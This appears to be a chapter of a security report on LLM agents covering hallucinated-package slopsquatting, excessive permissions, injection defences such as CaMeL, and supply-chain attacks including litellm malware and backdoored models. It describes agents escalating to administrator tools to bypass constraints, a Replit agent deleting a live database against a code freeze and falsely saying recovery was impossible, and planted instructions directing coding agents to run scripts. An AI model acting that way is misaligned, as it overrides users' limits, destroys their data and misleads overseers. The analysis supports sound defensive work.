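An agent can remove even that chance for a person to notice. The best-documented case involves packages, which are bundles of code that programmers publish for others to use. Most JavaScript packages are on a public registry called npm, and most Python packages are on one called PyPI. The npx command fetches a package from npm and runs it immediately.

In October 2025 a programmer added 47 LLM-written "skills" to a public code repository. A skill is a text file with instructions for an agent on how to do a certain kind of task. Two of these files included instructions to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The model had apparently merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people copied the files, mostly by duplicating the whole repository, and someone translated them into Japanese. By January 2026 the name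 was in 237 repositories.

On 14 January Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name react-codeshift and published an empty package under it, as he describes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. Automatic mirrors and security scanners usually download a new package of this kind 60 to 100 times on the first day and then stop. React-codeshift had about 74 downloads on the first day, but it still had between one and four on each of the next five days.

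Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills. This is likely but not certain, because a download count does not show who ran the command, and a few people may have copied it by hand. Nobody was harmed, but if an attacker had owned the name, each of those downloads could have run the attacker's code.

The agents that ran the command accurately followed a written instruction, but the instruction contained another model's hallucination. Once people save a hallucination in a file, later readers can mistake it for documentation.

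### An attacker predicts the false answer

An attacker could have registered react-codeshift as easily as Eriksen did. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that models invent and uses the package to infect whoever installs it. This resembles typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package, but relies on the model's errors rather than the programmer's typos.

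The attacker asks one or more models many ordinary programming questions and notes every package in the answers that does not exist. They then publish malware under some of those names. Later, a programmer asks a similar question, receives code that calls for one of the invented packages, and installs that package. Before the attacker registered the name, the installation would have failed with an error message, but now it succeeds and can run the attacker's code on the programmer's machine. The attacker has not contacted the programmer, altered the model or added any text to its context.

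This works only if models repeat their mistakes, and they do. *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026), by the security vendor Xygeni, reports an experiment in which researchers ran the same prompts ten times. Of the invented names, 43% appeared in all ten runs and 58% more than once.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, using questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and prompts that a model had written from descriptions of popular packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named and 21.7% of those that open-source models named did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

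*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The fourth version of the study, from November 2026, covers 199,840 generations and checks every package name against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, had a higher rate than both Claude models and about the same rate as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

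So a leading open model fell within the commercial range, but the commercial models had barely improved on the best of 2024. The true improvement may be even smaller, because Churilov excludes some correct names that a simpler check would count as invented. The old prompts may also have been in the newer models' training data, which would lower the rates. On the other hand, the study did not test agents that can search for a package before naming it. Small open models remain far worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some very small.

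The average rate matters less to an attacker than whether many users will receive the same name. All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by one character. An attacker can't register all of them, because four of the npm names are in a namespace that another organisation controls, and PyPI also blocks some names. But an attacker who registers any available name could reach users of several companies' models at once.

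Attackers seem to have been slow to use this opportunity. Within roughly six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1%. A registration does not prove an attack, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. One of the 25 contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

The study also includes an accidental experiment, because the list of names common to all the models was mistakenly public from April to November. The published names were no more likely to be registered than unpublished ones. This is only mildly reassuring, since the open archive holding the list was downloaded just 20 times and the comparison could have detected only a large increase.

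The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. The records don't show whether the attackers chose those names because models suggested them, but a programmer who followed such a suggestion while the malware was still available would have installed it.

### Is hallucination a security risk or a quality defect?

Many engineers would call an invented account number a bug, not a security problem, because they see security as defence against adversaries. On this view, ordinary testing and quality control are the right response, since a hallucinating model doesn't adapt to defences as an attacker does. A broader definition would also make the term "security" less useful, because almost any software error could count, including a wrong date in a pub quiz answer.

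The usual definitions of security, however, also cover accidents. The company's ledger loses its integrity whether the £4,200 went astray through theft or a wrong guess, and least privilege has always been meant to limit accidental damage too. OWASP lists misinformation among the risks of LLM applications even when no attacker is involved.

Slopsquatting also poses a problem for the narrow view, because attackers may later exploit a defect that nobody exploits now. Spracklen and colleagues note that an early assessment of code-writing models rated the risk that they would suggest malicious packages as low, and did not explicitly cover invented package names. A team that had treated invented names as a code-quality issue would have had no reason to ask who might register them.

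Whether a hallucination is a security problem depends on where the output goes, so neither side is right in general. The wrong date in the pub quiz is a quality defect, but the same kind of error becomes a security problem when it can authorise a payment, install software or take up the time of people who repair vulnerabilities. A company's security review should therefore start with what relies on the model's answers, and a lower error rate does not make that review unnecessary. The objection is still right that an invented account number has no culprit to find, and most methods for catching intruders will not detect it.

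### Grounding answers in sources

The most common defence is to give the model a reliable source and tell it to answer from that source. The purchasing assistant does this when it looks up the invoice instead of relying on what the model learned in training. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, adding retrieved information to the prompt cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. No other method in the comparison did as well, and some made the problem worse.

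Even so, more than a tenth of the packages were invented. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study in which commercial legal research tools fabricated material 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search a case database before answering. A search may return the wrong document or nothing at all, and Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive to guess remains in those cases. The empty account field is one example, because the assistant looks in the right place and finds no answer.

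Grounding also gives the model more outside text. If anyone can write to the source, an attacker can plant false facts or instructions there, as the EchoLeak researchers did with an email that Copilot retrieved. A company that adds a document search to reduce hallucination may therefore increase its exposure to prompt injection.

### Letting the model abstain

An application can also let the model decline a question, which then goes to a person. How confident the model should be before answering depends on the stakes. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *L* points, answering gains points on average only when the probability of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). Suppose a correct automatic payment saves £5 of a clerk's time and a wrong one loses £4,200. Then *L* is 840, and the assistant should pay only if the payment is more than about 99.9% likely to be correct.

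Models have some information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But this falls far short of what a payment system needs. In the SimpleQA results, models answered between 9% and 20% of all questions incorrectly, even with the safeguard of answering twice.

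Comparing two answers catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but the package names most useful to a slopsquatting attacker are the ones a model invents every time. If both answers contain the same invented package, the check would let it through. Asking another model helps less if the two models are related. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested a small Llama model with a larger one from the same family as a backup, and the larger model also failed about 84% of the prompts that the smaller one had failed.

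### Checking against an authoritative register

Ordinary software can compare the model's output with a trusted list, as the bank does if it pays only approved suppliers. This is the strongest of the three defences because it does not depend on the model. It still misses a wrong answer that matches an entry on the list, such as another approved supplier's account.

For packages, the obvious check is whether the name exists in the registry. An application can run this check after the model has answered or, as *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes, while the model is still writing. This blocks names that nobody has registered. But Spracklen and colleagues warn that an attacker can defeat the check by registering the hallucinated name, a tactic known as slopsquatting.

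Raj and Sahu measured the size of this gap with 300 prompts, about a third of them designed to provoke mistakes. Their system flagged package names 179 times, but the name was missing from PyPI in only about half of those cases. The rest were registered packages flagged by a second check, based mainly on how many maintainers they had and whether they linked to a GitHub page. A flag does not mean that a package is malicious, and at least one of these names seems to belong to a legitimate project. An attacker who knew about the second check could also add a maintainer and a link.

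Anyone with an email address can add a package to PyPI, whereas only the finance department can add a supplier to the supplier list. A package's presence on PyPI therefore doesn't show that it is safe or that it is the one the programmer needed. A company can get closer to the protection of the supplier list by keeping its own list of reviewed packages and letting its agents install only those.

Many false answers cannot be checked against a register. Nobody keeps a list of undiscovered vulnerabilities, for example, so curl's team has to read the code to check a report of a new one.

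## Excessive permissions: more access than the task needs

A list of approved suppliers protects the company only if the purchasing assistant cannot change the list. If the assistant's login to the accounting system also lets it add suppliers, a hostile email could get it to add a stranger's account and then pay it. The bank's check would work as designed but still allow the £4,200 payment, because the stranger's account would be on the list.

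OWASP covers excessive permissions under the category "excessive agency", which rose from sixth place in its 2025 list to third in 2026. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and incident data agree most clearly. Zenity sells security software for agents, so it has a commercial interest in that ranking.

### Functions, permissions and autonomy

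OWASP traces excessive agency to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

Excessive functionality means that the application's tools can do things the task does not require. The purchasing assistant has to look up invoices, but the company may have bought a connector that can also edit and delete them. Sometimes a developer switches to a better plugin and forgets to disconnect the old one, so the model can still call it. Open-ended tools are an extreme case. If an application only has to write a file, but its developer gives the model a tool that runs any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the model can do almost anything the computer allows. OWASP recommends building a tool that only writes files.

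OWASP uses "excessive permissions" in a narrower sense, to mean that the account a tool uses in another system can do more than the tool needs. The invoice tool might offer the model a single function, "find invoice", but log in to the database with an account that can also change and delete records. If the tool works properly, the model can't use it to delete records. But a badly written tool might pass on a deletion command hidden in the search text, or a malicious connector could use the account directly, and the database would accept the command in either case.

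Excessive autonomy means the application takes high-impact actions without anyone confirming them. OWASP gives the example of a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking. Even if the purchasing assistant has only the payment function it needs and a bank login that covers only approved suppliers, it could still pay a disputed £40,000 invoice overnight.

A company has to deal with each of these separately. A read-only database account does not stop overnight payments, and an approval step for payments does not stop the connector from deleting invoices.

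### How applications end up with too much access

Broad access is usually quicker to set up than narrow access. In the procurement example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits the agent's privileges. The organisation had granted the agent broad access "to reduce friction" and reviewed its permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents later came to rely on its output and trust it implicitly, so a compromise could spread further than anyone had considered at deployment.

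Agents also inherit access from the computer they run on, which Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls ambient authority. Cloud servers often keep passwords and keys in environment variables, which are settings that programs started there can read. A coding agent on such a server passes the keys to any command it runs, even if the agent's only job is to write documentation. Goel describes an attacker who puts commands in a project's README file. The agent runs them as part of its analysis, and they send the keys to the attacker.

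Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, may not solve this. Many coding agents can start an automated process that tests and deploys software, and that process often runs outside the sandbox with much broader permissions than the agent has.

Another common source is a shared service account. An assistant may serve hundreds of employees but connect to the company's documents through one account that can open everybody's files. Any employee, or anyone who takes over an employee's account, can then use the assistant to get documents that the employee couldn't open directly.

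Software usually identifies itself with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal tokens that never change, are shared by several agents or are poorly protected. Anyone who holds an agent's token can act as that agent. A long-lived token also keeps working after the job it was issued for ends.

Finally, a system may check an agent's permissions only when the agent starts and reuse the result for later requests. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps using its start-up approval, even for account functions that should need a new check for every request. The organisation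 has also not separated its agents properly, so the attacker then moves on to the ones that handle billing and refunds.

### Agents that pick the more powerful tool

Unnecessary access matters more because models often use it. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 tools for reading files, writing files and running shell commands. The task needed only the file tools, but the agent used the shell tool in four of ten runs.

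Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, studied this behaviour on a much larger scale, testing eleven models on 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. In each task the agent could choose from six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with more than the task required, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip an approval step. Any of the six could do the job alone. Two models checked this for every task, and human reviewers then discarded the doubtful tasks.

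The first call to an ordinary tool always failed with a temporary error, such as an unavailable server, but a second call to the same tool would have worked. The high-privilege tools worked on the first call. The researchers counted a violation if the agent used a high-privilege tool within five turns while it still had an ordinary tool left to try.

In one task, a user asked a small Qwen model to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returned an error message that said to try again. Instead of retrying, the model called an administrator's tool that bypassed the usual constraints and forced the enrolment through. It then correctly told the user that the enrolment had succeeded.

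The table shows how often each model committed a violation, calculated from the study's results for each type of risk.

| Model | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% |
| GLM-5 | 9% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 3% |

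Errors made the behaviour much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but did so in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two. The measure is strict, since a person who had failed with two tools might also ask an administrator for help instead of trying a third. But brief outages are routine in real systems, so an agent that responds to them by choosing high-privilege tools will do so regularly.

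Most models were especially prone to taking administrator rights or skipping safety checks, and least likely to extend an action to other users or systems. Newer models have been released since the study and may do better.

Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce violations. Yang and colleagues applied a published method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its violation rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A Ministral model's violation rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense because enrolling a student is not harmful, so the model has no reason to refuse. Telling agents to prefer low privileges and to retry before escalating reduced violations, but less so once tools began to fail.

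Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for finishing the task with ordinary tools and −1 for escalating too early. The share of cases in which Qwen3-8B took unnecessary privileges fell from 65% to 27%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. That is a large improvement, but the remaining rate is still high, and the training tasks had the same six-tool design as the test.

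The agents had permission to use all six tools, so no software blocked the violations. Removing the three high-privilege tools would have reduced the violation rate to zero for every model, and every task would still have been possible. In real work, however, an agent may need administrator rights for one job in fifty, and the owner could grant them for that job only.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' software. He reported that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, even though he had declared a code freeze and told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data, but he restored it with Replit's rollback function.

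Nobody attacked the system, and the agent used access it legitimately had. The model ran a destructive command against an explicit instruction and gave a false answer about recovery that could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it.

The first error was serious because an agent for writing and testing code could change the live database. The code freeze was only text in the model's context, so it could not block the command. If the agent had been working on a test copy, the same command would have destroyed data that nobody needed.

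Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The separation protects customers' live data even if the model repeats the mistake.

### Narrower and shorter-lived access

The most direct remedy is to issue access for one job at a time. When the clerk asks the purchasing assistant to pay Harlow Paper, the company's software could create a token that allows one payment of up to £4,200 to Harlow's account and expires after five minutes. Someone who stole the token could use it only to pay Harlow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions and advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

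A different fix for a shared service account is to give the assistant only the rights of the employee who is asking, through what Goel calls on-behalf-of tokens. If the employee can't open a document, neither can the assistant. Hardy's remedy for the compiler was similar, in that the compiler would have used the user's own rights to write the user's output.

OWASP adds that the bank or database should itself check every request against the security policy and decide whether to allow it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle complete mediation. It removes the stale approval in the support-ticket example, because the system looks up the agent's rights for each request. OWASP also recommends logs and limits on how many actions an agent can take in a given period. These give people time to notice a bad action before the agent repeats it many times, though they do not prevent the action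 itself.

Someone has to define the scopes, run the system that issues tokens, and deal with legitimate jobs that fail because a scope was too narrow.

### Human approval

An application can ask a person to confirm an action before carrying it out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this where a mistake would have serious consequences, for example when an agent wants to delete important records or reset a system. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise a misled model could classify a payment to a stranger as routine.

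Approval works only if the person checks properly. Suppose the clerk approves 100 payments a day and one in 2,000 is wrong. The clerk will see a wrong payment about once every 20 working days, after approving roughly 2,000 correct ones. Few people stay alert under those conditions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Goel calls this approval fatigue, and rates human approval as highly secure but says it reduces speed and autonomy.

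The obvious response is to ask for approval less often. The agencies suggest sorting actions by likely impact and by whether they can be undone. The purchasing assistant could pay a regular supplier's usual monthly invoice without asking, but request approval when the account number is new or the sum is unusually large. The clerk would then see perhaps three requests a day, most of them worth checking.

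The approval screen should show the clerk the old account number from the accounting system and the new one from the payment request, instead of relying on the model's summary. The summary may repeat the attacker's story, for instance that Harlow has changed banks.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest that several agents approve the action instead of a person. Agents don't get tired, but if they all read the same email, the same trick might work on all of them.

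### When the model reads a stranger's text

David C's rule of thumb was that a model's privileges should fall to the level of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Software can enforce this if it tracks where information came from. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier system called FIDES that comes close to the rule. FIDES labels the model's whole context according to how secret and how trustworthy its contents are. When the model reads a stranger's email, the context's trust level drops, and the software blocks any tool that requires more trust.

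The labels follow simple arithmetic. A value that depends on several sources is as secret as the most secret of them and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy. If levels are numbers, a value made from sources 1 and 2 gets

secrecy = max(secrecy₁, secrecy₂), trust = min(trust₁, trust₂)

A tool may receive a value only if the value is at least as trusted as the tool requires and no more secret than the tool is allowed to receive. A summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, even if it looks harmless.

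Under this rule, once the purchasing assistant had read a supplier's email, it couldn't pay anyone until it restarted with an empty context. Most newer designs avoid this restriction by keeping untrusted text away from the model that selects actions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues from IBM, Google, ETH Zürich and elsewhere collected six such designs. In each, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The researchers do not expect general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model to offer reliable guarantees, so each design limits what the agent can do.

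| Pattern | How an application works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | The content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns only a limited answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
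| Dual LLM | One model plans and has tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | The values that the reading model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which ordinary software runs | The values that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The application turns a user's request into a query and then deletes the request from the context | The query, but not the wording of the reply |

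Context-minimisation is meant to counter direct injection. In one example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system removes the customer's message from the model's context before the model writes its reply.

The map-reduce pattern would suit a company that wants to forward all of this month's invoices to its accountants. A malicious file could cause the application to classify it as an invoice, but could not make the application open other files. The attacker would gain very little, since sending a fake invoice would have had the same effect.

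### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known design that uses the code-then-execute pattern. It builds on Willison's dual LLM pattern and adds labels that record where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. In the purchasing assistant, CaMeL would work roughly as follows.

1. The clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoice in Harlow Paper's latest email. The request goes to a privileged model, which sees the request and the descriptions of the tools but not the email.
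2. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email   = read_latest_email("Harlow Paper")
number  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the invoice number", email)
invoice = look_up_invoice(number)
pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It calls the tools and stores the results without showing them to the privileged model.
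4. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model. That model has no tools and must answer in a set format.
5. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, which is a small piece of code that looks at the tool, the values and their labels and either allows or refuses the call.

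Suppose the email is forged and contains an instruction to skip the lookup and pay a new account. Only the quarantined model reads that instruction, and it can't pay anyone or change the program. At most, the attacker can make it return the wrong invoice number. The program would then look up and perhaps pay some other invoice, so the company would still want a policy for that case. But the attacker's account number never reaches the payment tool, however persuasive the email is.

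According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

### Several agents working together

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that splitting the purchasing assistant into one agent that reads email and another that makes payments may not be safe, even if both use CaMeL.

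In one system, a coordinating agent gives work to a database agent and a notification agent, and CaMeL protects each of the three. A user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants' details. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator never acted on it, because their planning models never received it. But the coordinator included the summary, which contained the instruction, in its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as a request from its user, so its planning model received the instruction and added the email to its program.

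Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next. To prevent this, they give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool.

They tested the remedy with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. On average, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the two channels. The success rate without CaMeL varied widely by model, at 36.1% against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5.

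A company using GPT-5.5 may still need CaMeL despite these figures, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks and the researchers warn that GPT-5.5's zero may not hold against attackers who adapt. CaMeL's protection against changes to the plan does not depend on how clever the planted text is. However, the researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so their results provide little evidence about whether it stops an attacker who keeps the plan's steps but changes a value in one of them.

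### The cost in usefulness

On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The rate fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The two-channel version lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

Much of the difficulty comes from planning before seeing the data. The privileged model has to write code that handles tool outputs it hasn't seen, so developers must describe the format of every output in advance. The design can't handle some requests at all. If the clerk asks it to "deal with this morning's post", the right actions depend on the contents of emails that the planning model isn't allowed to read.

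Strict rules about data have even greater drawbacks. Girrens and Wang's SPA, a 2026 successor to CaMeL, writes a complete plan once and checks all of its data flows before any tool runs. Their introductory example resembles the purchasing assistant. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and remember the details, and on Tuesday tells it to pay. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the agent can follow the correct plan and still pay the attacker, without reading a malicious instruction.

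SPA's data checks reduced the number of successful attacks in AgentDojo from four out of 949 to zero. They also reduced the share of ordinary tasks SPA completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because they rejected plans that used outside information in a sensitive action. These results probably understate the checks' value, since planning in advance already defeats most planted instructions, and the checks are mainly meant to catch false values such as the account number on Monday's invoice.

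The purchasing assistant shows how SPA can block legitimate work. In the program above, the invoice number comes from an email, so SPA treats it as untrusted. The invoice that the accounting system returns for that number is then untrusted too, and a payment tool that requires trusted input would reject it, so the assistant could not do its job. CaMeL's policies can be more flexible, for example by allowing a payment whenever the account number itself came from the accounting system. Girrens and Wang point out that the protection then depends on someone writing each policy correctly.

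They suggest a compromise in which software raises the trust level of a value after an explicit check. That check could be a match with the list of approved suppliers, provided the assistant can't edit the list.

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness. CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do an hour's work before a policy stops it. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a map of all the paths it could take and checks them against rules before anything runs. One rule is

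AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means the value depends on an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount an outsider could have influenced. Rules can also cover the order of events, such as requiring approval before a certain step. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker produces a path that breaks it, which the planning model can use to repair the plan. SPA doesn't allow a second attempt, so that a model can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes.

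### Are excessive permissions a risk in themselves?

Excessive permissions arguably only make other risks worse. Permission to delete invoices does no harm until something such as an injection, a hallucination or a stolen token leads to its misuse, and the permission then determines only how much damage follows. OWASP's 2025 definition gives this view some support, because it describes damage that begins with a bad output from the model. If so, a company that lists permissions as a separate risk may count the same losses twice.

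The warning about double counting is fair. Lemkin's database was lost through both a model's error and the access the model had, so a tally of losses should include it once. But if that overlap were a reason to drop excessive permissions from the list of risks, it would also be a reason to drop prompt injection, since a planted instruction does no harm through an assistant that has no access to anything valuable.

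Excessive access can cause harm even when the model makes no mistake and nobody attacks. Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant what is planned for their department. The assistant searches with its shared account, finds a confidential redundancy plan that the employee has no right to see, and summarises it accurately. An injection filter would have nothing to block, and a more accurate model would give the same answer. The company can prevent this only by changing what the assistant is allowed to open.

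An owner can also find excess access before anything goes wrong, which is unusual. The purchasing assistant's owner can list everything its accounts can do, compare that with what the assistant has needed over the past few months, and withdraw the rest. A few jobs will then fail until someone restores the rarely used rights they depend on.

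## Supply-chain exposure: trust in components made by others

Even if the purchasing assistant's accounts have only the permissions their tasks need, most of the software using them comes from outside the company. This supply-chain exposure matters because a maker may be malicious, or an attacker may take over an honest maker's account and publish software under the maker's name.

### What an application takes from others

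| Component | What it is | What a malicious version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learned in training, shared as files | Make the model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights that modifies a model | Add a hidden trigger to a sound model |
| Training data | Documents and examples that a model learns from | Teach the model a hidden trigger |
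| Software package | Code that a programmer publishes for others to use | Run commands under the application's account |
| Tool connector | Software that links the model to a system such as email | Copy or alter what passes through it, or mislead the model |
| Agent skill | Instructions for a kind of task, often with scripts | Run commands or mislead the model |
| Hosted service | A model or other function on a provider's servers | Read or change whatever the application sends |

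Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. Each outside system, such as the accounting software, has an MCP server. The assistant requests a list of tools from every server, which returns each tool's name, its inputs and a description in ordinary language. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports that agent frameworks (ready-made code for building agents) copy this description word for word into the model's context. The model needs the description to determine when to call the tool, but the protocol doesn't limit its length or content.

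Installing a component means trusting it, because its code runs with the application's rights, its text enters the context, or both. A package inside the purchasing assistant can read the token for the bank account because the assistant has to read it too. Skills usually both run code and add text to the context. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, note that a skill typically gets the user's full privileges on the computer, with little scrutiny at installation. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, points out that a malicious skill can also act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

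### The litellm compromise

litellm is a free Python package that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. People install it 15 to 20 million times in a typical week. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two versions containing malware. Unlike slopsquatted packages, these were releases of a real and popular project. Datadog Security Labs traces them to a campaign that had already compromised other software, including the security scanner Trivy.

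litellm's developers ran Trivy in the automated process that tested and published their software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain what they believe happened. Dholakia is the chief executive of LiteLLM, the company behind the package, and Jaff is its chief technology officer.

1. The developers had not fixed the version of Trivy, so their process picked up a compromised copy.
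2. Every step of the process shared one environment, where the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps.
3. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, the Python package registry.
4. The attacker used the stolen credentials to upload the two versions directly to PyPI, without changing the project's source code.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for environment variables, database passwords, credentials for cloud services, and keys for logging in to other computers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a server whose name resembled the project's. In the second version, the malware ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use litellm.

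FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, was the first to report the attack to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) recounts that an MCP connector in the code editor Cursor depended on litellm and had fetched the new version automatically. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

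The published accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. People normally install litellm about 1,700 times a minute across all versions. The malicious versions had over 119,000 downloads, which would be nearly 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, but about 780 a minute over two and a half hours. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations were simply taking the newest version. The download count doesn't measure how many organisations lost secrets.

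### Model files that run code

Loading a model can also run a stranger's code. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake model on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the model's configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code. If a user had turned on the option to trust such code, the code ran before the computer read any weights. Hugging Face disabled the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

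A model file can also carry instructions for an agent. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports on five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five used a tampered chat template, the small script that formats each prompt for the model. Two also had malware hidden at the end of the file, and their template made the model start every reply with a command that unpacked and ran it. In the other three, when a user typed "What is", the template instructed any coding agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

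### Models with a hidden trigger

A model can be dangerous even if its files contain no malicious code. A backdoored model has learned a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a certain phrase or date.

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in a model by adding documents to its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A hundred such documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

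The experiment shows that a larger quantity of clean data is not a defence in itself. It doesn't show that a stranger could make a commercial model steal money by publishing 250 web pages, because the result was only gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor.

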